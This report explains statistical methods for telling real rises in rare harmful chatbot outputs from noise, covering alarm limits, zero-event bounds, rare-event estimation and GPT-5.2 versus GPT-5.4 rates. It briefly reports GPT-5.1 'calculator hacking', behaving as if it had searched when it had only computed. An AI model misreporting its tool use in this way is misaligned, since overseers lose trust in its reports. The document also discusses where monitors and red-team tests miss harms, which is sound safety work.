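# Telling a Real Rise in Rare Harmful AI Outputs from Noise

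## What does it mean for the rate of a rare harmful output to rise?

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models to the public as chat assistants and test each one before release. Measurement can also continue after release, on what the model does with real users. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why it should. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and a model can give different answers to the same input. They also found that the field has few settled methods, and they list detecting drift (a change in a system's behaviour over time) among its open difficulties.

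Rare harms make that difficulty worse. Suppose a chat assistant gives unsafe advice about self-harm in a few replies out of every hundred thousand, and its developer finds 10 such replies one week and 16 the next. That is a 60% increase in something that may lead to deaths, but an unchanged model that averages 10 a week will produce 16 or more in about one week out of twenty. A rise in the rate means that any one reply is now more likely to be harmful than before. The developer can't observe that probability, only the counts, which vary even when the probability stays the same.

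### From a log to a count

WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models, gives an idea of what a deployed model's conversation log holds. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, each WildChat record contains the full text of the conversation, the user's country and state, and a hash of the user's IP address (a scrambled code that stands in for the address). A company can recognise returning users more reliably in its own log, because people sign in. Logs don't mark harmful replies, so somebody has to look for them.

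There are too many outputs to read them all, so the developer draws a random sample and passes it to a judge. The judge is usually another language model following written instructions (an LLM judge), but it may be a person. A graded output is one that a judge has checked. The harm rate is the share of a model's outputs that fall in a defined harmful category, usually given per 100,000, and the baseline is the harm rate that the developer treats as normal.

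Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used roughly this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper of June 2026. They sampled user turns (single messages within a conversation) uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and had a language model grade only the assistant's last reply in each sampled conversation against 20 categories of misbehaviour, including self-harm, extremism and lying about tool use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort people's beliefs and choices, graded whole conversations instead. A small model first screened 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and discarded those it judged irrelevant, and a larger model graded the rest. In validation, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the larger model would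 never have seen roughly a tenth of them.

### The denominator and the unit

Interpreting a count of harmful outputs requires knowing how many outputs the judge graded. If the count goes from 10 to 20 while the number of graded outputs goes from 200,000 to 400,000, the rate stays at 5 per 100,000. If the count stays at 10 while the number of graded outputs halves, the observed rate doubles. During a period of growth, a chart of raw incident counts mostly reflects that growth.

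The rate also depends on which traffic the denominator includes. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They note that their rates describe only what remained. If a developer changes the exclusions between two periods, the rate can change even if the model's behavior doesn't.

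The rate also depends on whether we count messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. (These are signs of distress in what users wrote, not harmful replies.) For signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The user rate is seven times the message rate in the first case and five times in the second, so no fixed factor converts one to the other. The ratio depends on how each kind of event is spread across users.

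When people change how they use a chatbot, the rate of harm can rise by one measure and not by another. Suppose each reply has a 5 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. A conversation with ten replies then has about a 50 in 100,000 chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and a conversation with twenty replies has about a 100 in 100,000 chance. If people start to hold conversations twice as long, the rate per conversation roughly doubles while the rate per reply stays the same. Both rates are correct, but a parent worried about one child's evening with a chatbot may care about the rate per conversation, whereas an engineer who wants to know whether the model has changed will do better with the rate per reply.

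### Ten events a week

The rest of this report uses the example of a developer who grades 200,000 outputs a week, each a single reply. The baseline rate is 5 harmful outputs per 100,000, so the developer expects 10 a week. The developer worries that the rate may double to 10 per 100,000, which would raise the expected weekly count to 20.

These numbers are realistic. Williams and colleagues put the rate of unsafe self-harm replies from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, at 5.0 per 100,000 turns. They sampled about 200,000 conversations over about seven weeks for that model, and about 700,000 over two weeks for the later GPT-5.4. The developer in the example therefore grades more per week than OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 and less than it did for GPT-5.4.

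How far will the weekly count stray from 10 if nothing changes? Think of each graded output as the toss of a very lopsided coin that comes up "harmful" 5 times in 100,000. The number of harmful results in 200,000 tosses follows the binomial distribution, the ordinary law for counting successes in a fixed number of independent trials. When the trials are many and the chance in each is tiny, a simpler law gives practically the same answers, and it needs only one number, the expected count λ (here 200,000 × 0.00005 = 10). This is the Poisson distribution. As NIST's *Poisson Distribution* gives it, the probability of seeing exactly x events is

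P(x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √λ. For an expected 10 events a week, that is about 3.2, nearly a third of the expected count. Only about one week in eight has exactly 10 events, and 9 is just as likely. If the underlying rate stays the same, about 96% of weeks have between 4 and 16 events. A developer who published weekly counts could therefore truthfully report 4 harmful replies one week and 16 in a later week, a fourfold increase, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

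The relative spread shrinks as harmful events accumulate, from 32% of the expected count at 10 events to 10% at 100 and about 3% at 1,000. Grading more outputs reduces it only by finding more of these events. So although 200,000 graded outputs is a very large sample for most purposes, the developer learns little from it in one week about a harm this rare.

All of this assumes that harmful outputs are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the next more or less likely. In real traffic they often aren't, and the counts then vary more than the Poisson formula gives.

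### What fewer false alarms cost

The developer needs a rule for when to act. The simplest rule sets a limit and raises an alarm in any week when the count reaches it. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the underlying rate has not changed. A missed rise is a real increase that triggers no alarm. In continuous monitoring, a rule that misses a rise one week can usually still catch it in a later week, so it makes more sense to measure the detection delay, which is the time, or the number of outputs, between a real rise and the alarm.

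The average run length is the average number of weeks (or outputs) until the rule signals. It should be long while the rate stays at the baseline, so that false alarms are rare, and short once the rate has risen, so that the rise is detected quickly. The table gives the average run length for the running example, assuming Poisson counts and including the week of the alarm.

| Graded outputs a week | Alarm when the count reaches | Average run length at the baseline | Chance of an alarm in the first week after a doubling | Average run length after a doubling |
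|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15 | 12 weeks | 90% | 1.1 weeks |
| 200,000 | 17 | 37 weeks | 78% | 1.3 weeks |
| 200,000 | 20 | 290 weeks | 53% | 1.9 weeks |
| 400,000 | 34 | 370 weeks | 85% | 1.2 weeks |

With a limit of 15, the rule catches a doubling almost at once but gives a false alarm about four times a year. With a limit of 20, false alarms come more than five years apart, but the rule misses a real doubling in its first week nearly half the time. For a rule of this kind, only grading more outputs, as in the last row, improves both. Rules that combine evidence across weeks use the same data better, but they face the same tradeoff.

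The added delay looks small here because a doubling is a large change. If the rate rises by half, to an expected 15 events a week, the limit of 17 takes three weeks on average to signal and the limit of 20 takes eight. Over those eight weeks, the graded sample would contain around 40 more harmful replies than usual, and the sample is only part of the traffic.

Choosing the alarm limit is a judgement about how to weigh false alarms against delay. False alarms use up investigators' time, and after enough of them people stop looking, while delay leaves users exposed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the same trade-off in monitoring deployed models. The analyst sets the limit to control false alarms while the system is in its reference state, then looks for the procedure with the shortest delay.

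### Rises without a change in the model

Suppose the count really has gone up and stayed up for some time. The model may have become worse, for instance because the developer replaced it with a new version or rewrote its standing instructions. But four other things can raise the count even if the model answers any given request exactly as before.

Chance is the most familiar of them. In the running example, an unchanged model has 17 or more events in about 2.7% of weeks, so the probability of at least one such week in a year is roughly three in four.

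People may also start asking for different things. Sharma and colleagues rated about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle as having at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, against less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. With differences that large, a change in the traffic mix (the proportions of topics, languages and kinds of user) can greatly change the overall rate. For example, suppose a model fails on 100 per 100,000 requests from people in personal crisis and about 1 per 100,000 of all others. If crisis requests grow from 4% to 8% of traffic, the overall rate rises from about 5 to about 9 per 100,000, and the weekly count goes from 10 to 18. The model has not changed, but more people are receiving harmful replies, so the rise is still real after a developer traces it to the traffic mix.

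A change in the judge can raise the measured rate without any additional harm. Developers update their graders, reword the instructions, or change the definition of a category. Because nearly all outputs are harmless, even a tiny change in how the judge treats harmless ones can greatly affect the measured rate. If the judge begins to wrongly flag one harmless output in 20,000, that adds ten events a week and doubles the apparent rate. OpenAI warned in 2025 that with events this rare, even small differences in measurement can significantly alter the reported numbers, and that its future figures might not be comparable with past ones. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's failure rate on a set of difficult test prompts to compare it with those of later models, because the graders had changed since the original publication.

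Finally, the rise may come from a few heavy users. If the developer grades one output in fifty, a single person who gets 500 harmful replies from the model in a week will contribute about ten graded events, as many as everybody else together. Public logs suggest that a few users can account for much of a model's use. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied more than 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations and found that about 34% involved generating fiction. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, and 2% of users accounted for over 80% of the fiction conversations. (WildChat has no accounts, so "users" here means hashed IP addresses, a rough stand-in.) *Adopt ≠ Adapt* traces huge spikes in WildChat's daily number of conversations to large batches of prompts built from identical templates, as a program would send. Writing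 fiction is different from seeking harmful output, and people who use a free public demonstration site may differ from a company's ordinary customers. Still, if harmful requests cluster even half as strongly, a weekly count of 20 could reflect the behaviour of a handful of people.

In practice these explanations overlap, and the data may not be enough to separate them. Sharma and colleagues looked back over a year of Claude conversations and found that the share with moderate or severe distorting potential had increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they had to measure the rate among conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. Risky topics had become more common, but the rate had also risen within those topics, so the change in topics could not fully explain the increase. The timing roughly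 matched the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden step. Users may also have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Even with over 500,000 graded conversations, they could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

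## What can be concluded when no harmful output has been seen?

The harm in the running example turns up about ten times a week, but some of the harms that worry developers most, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, may not turn up at all. Suppose the developer grades 200,000 outputs for such a category and the judge flags none. The true rate might be zero, or it might be one in a million, in which case about four in five samples of this size would contain no harmful output. The sample can't distinguish between these two rates, but it is evidence against much higher rates, which would probably have produced at least one harmful output.

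### The rule of three

Let p be the true harm rate and n the number of graded outputs. Each output is harmless with probability 1 − p, so if the outputs are independent, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability falls as p rises. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so np is about 3 and

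p ≈ 3/n

When none of n outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200,000 clean outputs, the bound is 1.5 per 100,000. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of samples of this size would contain a harmful output. The 95% describes how the method performs over many samples. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below 1.5 per 100,000, which also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand.

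Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve the equation exactly instead of using the approximation. Their bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error (0.05 above). They had small medical trials in mind, such as a test of whether an added treatment helps prevent hearing loss from the cancer drug cisplatin. Up to 31% of patients permanently lose some hearing after an initial dose. By the exact formula, if none of the patients in the trial loses hearing, seven patients are enough to put the rate below 31% at 90% confidence, but six are not.

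Neither an upper bound nor the raw rate of zero is a good best guess of the true rate. Williams and colleagues wanted to compare predicted and observed rates by dividing one by the other, which fails when either is zero. They therefore replaced the raw rate K/N with (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), where K is the number of events and N the number of graded outputs. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a spread of plausible rates (the prior) and revises it using the data. It gives the average of the revised spread when the analyst starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no particular expectation.

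The table compares all three for samples with no events, in harmful outputs per 100,000.

| Clean outputs | Rule of three (95% upper bound) | Exact 95% upper bound | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15,000 | 13,900 | 2,400 |
| 313 | 958 | 953 | 159 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The approximation matters only for samples of a few dozen. The Jeffreys estimate is about a sixth of the bound. A developer who publishes one as if it were the other will mislead readers by a factor of about six.

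### How large a clean sample has to be

The same arithmetic, done in reverse, gives the number of outputs a developer must grade. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had several OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and graded the replies. They note that one event in 100,000 samples corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and that a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They describe 0.001% as the lowest rate they could estimate, but at that rate there is a 37% chance that 100,000 samples would contain no example of the behaviour.

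For catastrophic harms, the required sample becomes impractically large. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million graded outputs with no harmful ones among them. At 200,000 a week, the developer would need almost three years, and the model would probably change several times in that period. Williams and colleagues concede that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is just under 10%.

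Safety tests before release are much smaller than any of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs, and calls a clean result from a model that does produce harm a "false certification". A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, 73.1% of the time, and all of AdvBench, a similar set, 59.4% of the time. Reducing the chance of a clean result for this model to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test set in the review had 2,100. At the running example's baseline of 5 failures per 100,000, a model would pass every StrongREJECT prompt about 98% of the time.

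Small samples also mislead people who read the bound as an estimate. Some side effects of a drug are discovered only after it goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance tells companies to assign a frequency to such an effect by applying the rule of three to the number of people in the trials, and not by using the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. An effect that never appeared in a small trial can then be assigned a higher frequency than it really has. Similarly, if a developer grades only 2,000 replies in Welsh and finds none harmful, the bound is 150 per 100,000, which reflects the sample size more than the model's behavior in Welsh.

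### What weakens the bound

When researchers report zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients were studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to a chatbot log.

A judge's recall is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags. When no outputs are flagged, the rule of three bounds only the rate of flagged outputs at 3/n. The bound on the true rate of harmful outputs is 3/n divided by the recall. If none of 200,000 outputs are flagged, a recall of 50% doubles the bound from 1.5 to 3 per 100,000.

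The effective sample size may also be smaller than the number of outputs, because outputs from the same user are not independent. Suppose the 200,000 outputs come from 10,000 users, twenty each. In the extreme case, where each user's outputs are either all harmful or all harmless, the developer has only 10,000 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1.5 to 30 per 100,000. For real traffic, the bound lies somewhere between the two.

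### OpenAI's threshold for behaviour nobody has named

So far the developer has known which harm to look for. New kinds of misbehaviour are harder, since no grader exists for a category that nobody has defined, and an auditor has to notice the pattern first. Williams and colleagues dealt with this in the study of GPT-5.4. Before looking at the outcome they registered the prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They derived the rate in four steps:

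1. They assumed that their audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and they wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so they allowed each type 0.5%.
3. They looked for the rate at which a type would occur fewer than 10 times in the sample with probability 0.5%. A Poisson count with an expected value of 20 falls below 10 with just about that probability.
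4. The sample held about 700,000 replies, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000.

The audit then found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, which fits the prediction. On a service that answers a billion messages a day, a misbehaviour just under this threshold would still happen about 28,000 times daily.

The threshold is nearly seven times the bound of 0.43 per 100,000 that 700,000 clean outputs would give with one known harm and a perfect judge. Most of the gap comes from requiring 10 occurrences, which by itself raises the bound to about 2.2 per 100,000. The rest comes from allowing for 10 types, and allowing for 100 types would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

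The weak point is the first step, which assumes that the audit identifies every type of behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. The evidence for this is a single case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated deployment would have caught this before release, but they call the case limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common. In GPT-5.4 it occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, which would be nearly 250 times in a sample of 700,000. A type that occurs only 10 times in 700,000 replies is much easier to overlook. If the auditor recognised only half of the occurrences and still needed 10 to identify a type, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

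### The first event after a clean run

Suppose the developer grades 200,000 outputs one week and finds no harmful replies, then grades another 200,000 the next week and finds one. This can look like the start of a rise. How surprising would it be if the model had not changed?

Under the Jeffreys prior, after n clean outputs, the chance that the next m are also clean is about √(n/(n + m)). If the second sample is as large as the first, this is 1/√2, or 71%, so the chance of at least one event is 29%. It is this high because many rates that would produce an event every week or two, such as 0.3 per 100,000, are still plausible after a clean sample. If the analyst instead starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance of at least one event is 50%. By either calculation, a single event is weak evidence of a rise. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of two or more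 events in the second sample is about 12%, and the chance of three or more is about 5%.

The upper bound can fall even after the developer finds its first harmful reply. If the rate has stayed the same, the developer can pool the two weeks into 400,000 outputs with one event. The exact 95% upper bound for one event is about 4.7/n, or 1.2 per 100,000, which is lower than the 1.5 per 100,000 after the clean week. The bound falls because the developer has graded twice as many outputs. The Jeffreys estimate rises from 0.25 to about 0.37 per 100,000.

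The reply still matters because it proves that the model can produce the harm. A developer who finds weapon instructions in its logs will want to know how they got there, even if the rate of harmful replies has been constant.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Measuring a rate to within about 10% (one standard error) takes around 100 events, or about 100/p outputs, where p is the probability of the event per output. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is 100 billion outputs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Several research groups have looked for methods that need fewer outputs. Most of these methods make the harm more common in the sample and then correct the estimate to account for that.

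Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future work. A developer would draw extra conversations from the places where misbehaviour is likely, then weight the results by each place's true share of traffic. In the earlier example, people in crisis send 4% of requests but receive most of the harmful replies. A uniform sample of 200,000 measures the overall rate with a standard error of 1.6 per 100,000. If the developer instead draws half of the 200,000 from crisis requests, the standard error drops to 1.0 per 100,000. Most of the remaining error comes from the other 96% of traffic, where the developer expects to see only one harmful reply. The method helps little with failures in places nobody thought to oversample.

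In early work on language models, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would lead a model to choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. One family of their methods searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them. That fails when such inputs are too hard to find, so they also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and using that distribution to estimate the token's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points to a source of bias in the second approach, which treats parts of the activations as independent when they may only be uncorrelated.

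#### Borrowing a less safe model

More recent methods change the model and keep the request fixed. The technique is importance sampling. The analyst draws k outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and estimates the original model's rate as

(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of output xᵢ under the original and the altered model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge flags it and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in 10, with every harmful answer made more likely by the same factor. Among 500 outputs from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts for 1/1,000, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 outputs from the original model, the analyst would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

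Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built their altered models by steering. They averaged a model's activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to the activations as the model generated text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could mix the two models' predictions or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 outputs per request and checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

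They also found that one safe answer is weak evidence that a model will keep answering safely. They gave StrongREJECT's 313 requests to five models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. The probability of harm also depended on wording. On Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases had a probability of 19%. We can therefore conclude little about other phrasings of a request from a bound obtained on one.

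By the rule of three, if 10,000 ordinary samples for a request contain no harmful answer, the true rate can still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left such requests out of the comparison, so their lowest estimates, one of them 5 in a trillion, have no independent confirmation. The method also needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models don't have, and the judge's errors carry over into its estimates.

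Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, using a test in which they could verify the estimates. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a small set of added parameters so that the model produces the event more often. A penalty limits how far each next-token prediction strays from the original model's. If the penalty is too weak, the altered model learns one or two ways of producing the event and rarely produces it in other ways. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally far too high, when one of the rarely produced outputs appears and gets a very large weight.

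The researchers tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events consisted of a given word appearing somewhere in a short continuation. The researchers chose these artificial events because they could compute the true probability from the model's next-word predictions, without waiting for the word to appear. For word events rarer than one in 10 million, plain sampling needed on average over 800 times as much computing as the method, training included. After training, with 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

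With an error of that size, the method can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but it cannot detect a doubling. It is also unnecessary for more common events. When the event was three words in a set order, the method and plain sampling performed equally well at a rate somewhere between 3 and 10 events per 100,000. That is close to the baseline in the running example, so counting is still the sensible method for the developer's ten-a-week harm. Yang and colleagues have not shown how the method performs on real harms, for which nobody has trustworthy reference probabilities. The method also depends on a rough signal that points training towards the event, and if that signal overlooks some way of causing the harm, the observed samples may not reveal the gap.

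Other methods for finding rare outputs have similar problems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics that repeatedly rewrites the end of a finished text and tends to keep changes that move it towards the rare outcome. The paper tests this on a small model trained on children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own word events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

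#### Extrapolating from the worst requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set to predict what a larger set of requests would contain. It starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. All the answers in a test of 1,000 requests may be safe even though the requests' elicitation probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. A deployment with 100 times as many requests will include some with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test.

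To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

They tried this on requests that another model had written, asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging the full answer. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Their forecast was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

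With only ten points, the line shifts depending on which requests are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they note that attackers may adapt. They suggest also using the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic. A rise could warn a developer before the first harmful output appears, but it could come from worse requests as easily as from a worse model. Because the forecast errors are so large, only a large rise would stand out.

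## How many events does it take to see a rise?

Suppose the developer in the running example knows the baseline well from a long run of steady weeks and wants a weekly limit that an unchanged model reaches less than 1% of the time. By the Poisson formula, an unchanged model has 18 or more events in 1.4% of weeks and 19 or more in 0.7%, so the limit has to be 19. If the rate doubles, a week's count reaches that limit about 62% of the time.

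In a fixed-window comparison, the developer decides beforehand how many outputs to grade, counts the harmful ones, and tests once. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. A common target is 80% power with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

### When the baseline is only an estimate

Soon after a launch, a developer may not have a long run of steady weeks from which to estimate a baseline. Suppose there is only one earlier week, with 10 events, and the current week has 20. If the rate has not changed and both weeks have 200,000 graded outputs, each of the 30 events was equally likely to fall in either week. The current week's count then behaves like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 20 or more heads is 4.9%. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the rate has not changed. If the baseline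 were known to be 10 events a week, a count of 20 would have a p-value of only 0.35%. Comparing two single weeks gives weaker evidence because the true rate may have been about 15 a week all along, with a low count one week and a high one the next.

The method is called the conditional test, because it takes the total number of events as given. If the two windows differ in size, the coin is no longer fair. With n₀ outputs in the earlier window, n₁ in the current one and k events in all, the p-value for k₁ or more current events is

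p = Σ (from i = k₁ to k) C(k, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(k−i), where q = n₁/(n₀ + n₁)

and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i events out of k. If the earlier window is four weeks with 40 events, a current count of 20 gives a p-value of 1.1%. With ten weeks and 100 events it is 0.6%, not far from the result for a known baseline. A long baseline costs nothing if the developer has already graded those weeks, but it helps only if the model, the judge and the traffic stayed much the same throughout.

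The conditional test is conservative. Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated it alongside other tests at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*. When they tested for equal rates over equal windows, the conditional test's actual rate was 4% or less in two-thirds of their settings. The mid-p adjustment, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, brought the actual rate close to 5%. For 10 events against 20, it lowers the p-value from 4.9% to 3.5%.

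*A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) proposes an alternative to the conditional test. It estimates a common rate from both windows, then calculates how often that rate would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In an old example used in the paper, a sample of clover seed taken before shipping contains no weed seeds, and a sample of the same size taken on arrival contains three. For a difference in either direction, the conditional test gives a p-value of 25% and the new test gives 8.8%. A developer who finds no harmful replies one week and three the next, in samples of equal size, would get the same p-values, and neither would justify much confidence in a rise.

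### How many events are enough

To plan a comparison, the developer needs to know how many events give adequate power. A convenient approximation uses the square root of the count. The variance of a Poisson count grows with its mean, but the variance of its square root stays close to 1/4 (a standard deviation of about 1/2) once the mean is more than a few events. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a set of notes on sample sizes, bases its formula for counts on this fact.

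Let λ be the expected number of events in the window at the baseline, and let R be the factor by which the rate rises. With a known baseline, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm signals when the square root of the count is 1.645 standard deviations above √λ. To give 80% power, the raised mean √(Rλ) must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above that limit. The gap between the two means, √λ · (√R − 1), must therefore be 2.486 × 1/2, which gives

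λ = 1.55/(√R − 1)²

If the baseline comes from an earlier window of equal size, both square roots are noisy. The variance of their difference is twice as large, and so is the requirement:

λ = 3.09/(√R − 1)² in each window

The table applies the two formulas to the running example, in which 10 baseline events take a week to collect.

| Rise in the rate | Baseline events needed, baseline known | Weeks of grading after the rise | Baseline events needed per window, baseline estimated | Weeks of grading before and again after |
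|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 | 0.9 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 31 | 3.1 | 61 | 6.1 |
| 1.25-fold | 111 | 11 | 222 | 22 |
| 1.1-fold | 649 | 65 | 1,298 | 130 |

The approximation agrees well with exact calculations. With 9 expected events and a limit of 15 or more, the Poisson formula gives 79% power to detect a doubling. When the baseline is estimated, Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's exact sample sizes correspond to 20 baseline events per window for a doubling and 62 to 66 for a 1.5-fold rise.

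Smaller rises take many more events to detect because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the rise. A 1.5-fold rise takes more than three times as many events as a doubling, and a 10% rise takes about 70 times as many. With an estimated baseline, a developer who grades 200,000 outputs a week would need two and a half years of data for each of the two periods being compared to confirm a 10% rise. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% also increases the number of events needed to detect a doubling, from 9 to about 15 with a known baseline and from 18 to about 29 with an estimated one.

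The formulas give the number of events needed, so a rarer harm requires grading proportionally more outputs. At a baseline of 0.5 per 100,000, or 1 in 200,000, seeing a doubling would take 3.6 million graded replies before the change and as many after it. OpenAI's simulation method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

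### What changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues list the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT traffic for successive models. Multiplying these rates by the sample sizes (about 200,000 for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4) gives approximate counts. From these counts, the conditional test gives the chance that sampling alone would produce a change at least as large in the observed direction.

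These counts are uncertain because the sample sizes are in conversations and the rates are per reply. At least some models must have had more graded replies than conversations. GPT-5, which also has about 200,000 conversations, has a reported extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000, but a single event in 200,000 replies would give a rate of 0.5. For GPT-5.2, the paper's smoothed rates, which add half an event to each count, differ from the raw rates by at most 0.1 per 100,000, which fits a sample of 500,000 replies or more. The last two columns of the table give the p-value under each assumption about the number of replies.

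| Category | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Approximate events (200,000 and 700,000 replies) | p-value | p-value if GPT-5.2 had 500,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 2 and 32 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 36 and 273 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 177 and 771 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | 14 and 86 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
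| Violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | 23 and 96 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 10 and 26 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The rises in extremism, hate and sexual content are too large to be sampling noise under either assumption. The rise in sexual content involving minors is probably also too large, but with the smaller sample it would be unconvincing after accounting for the nine categories tested. The changes in violence and self-harm could easily be chance, with no change in the underlying rates.

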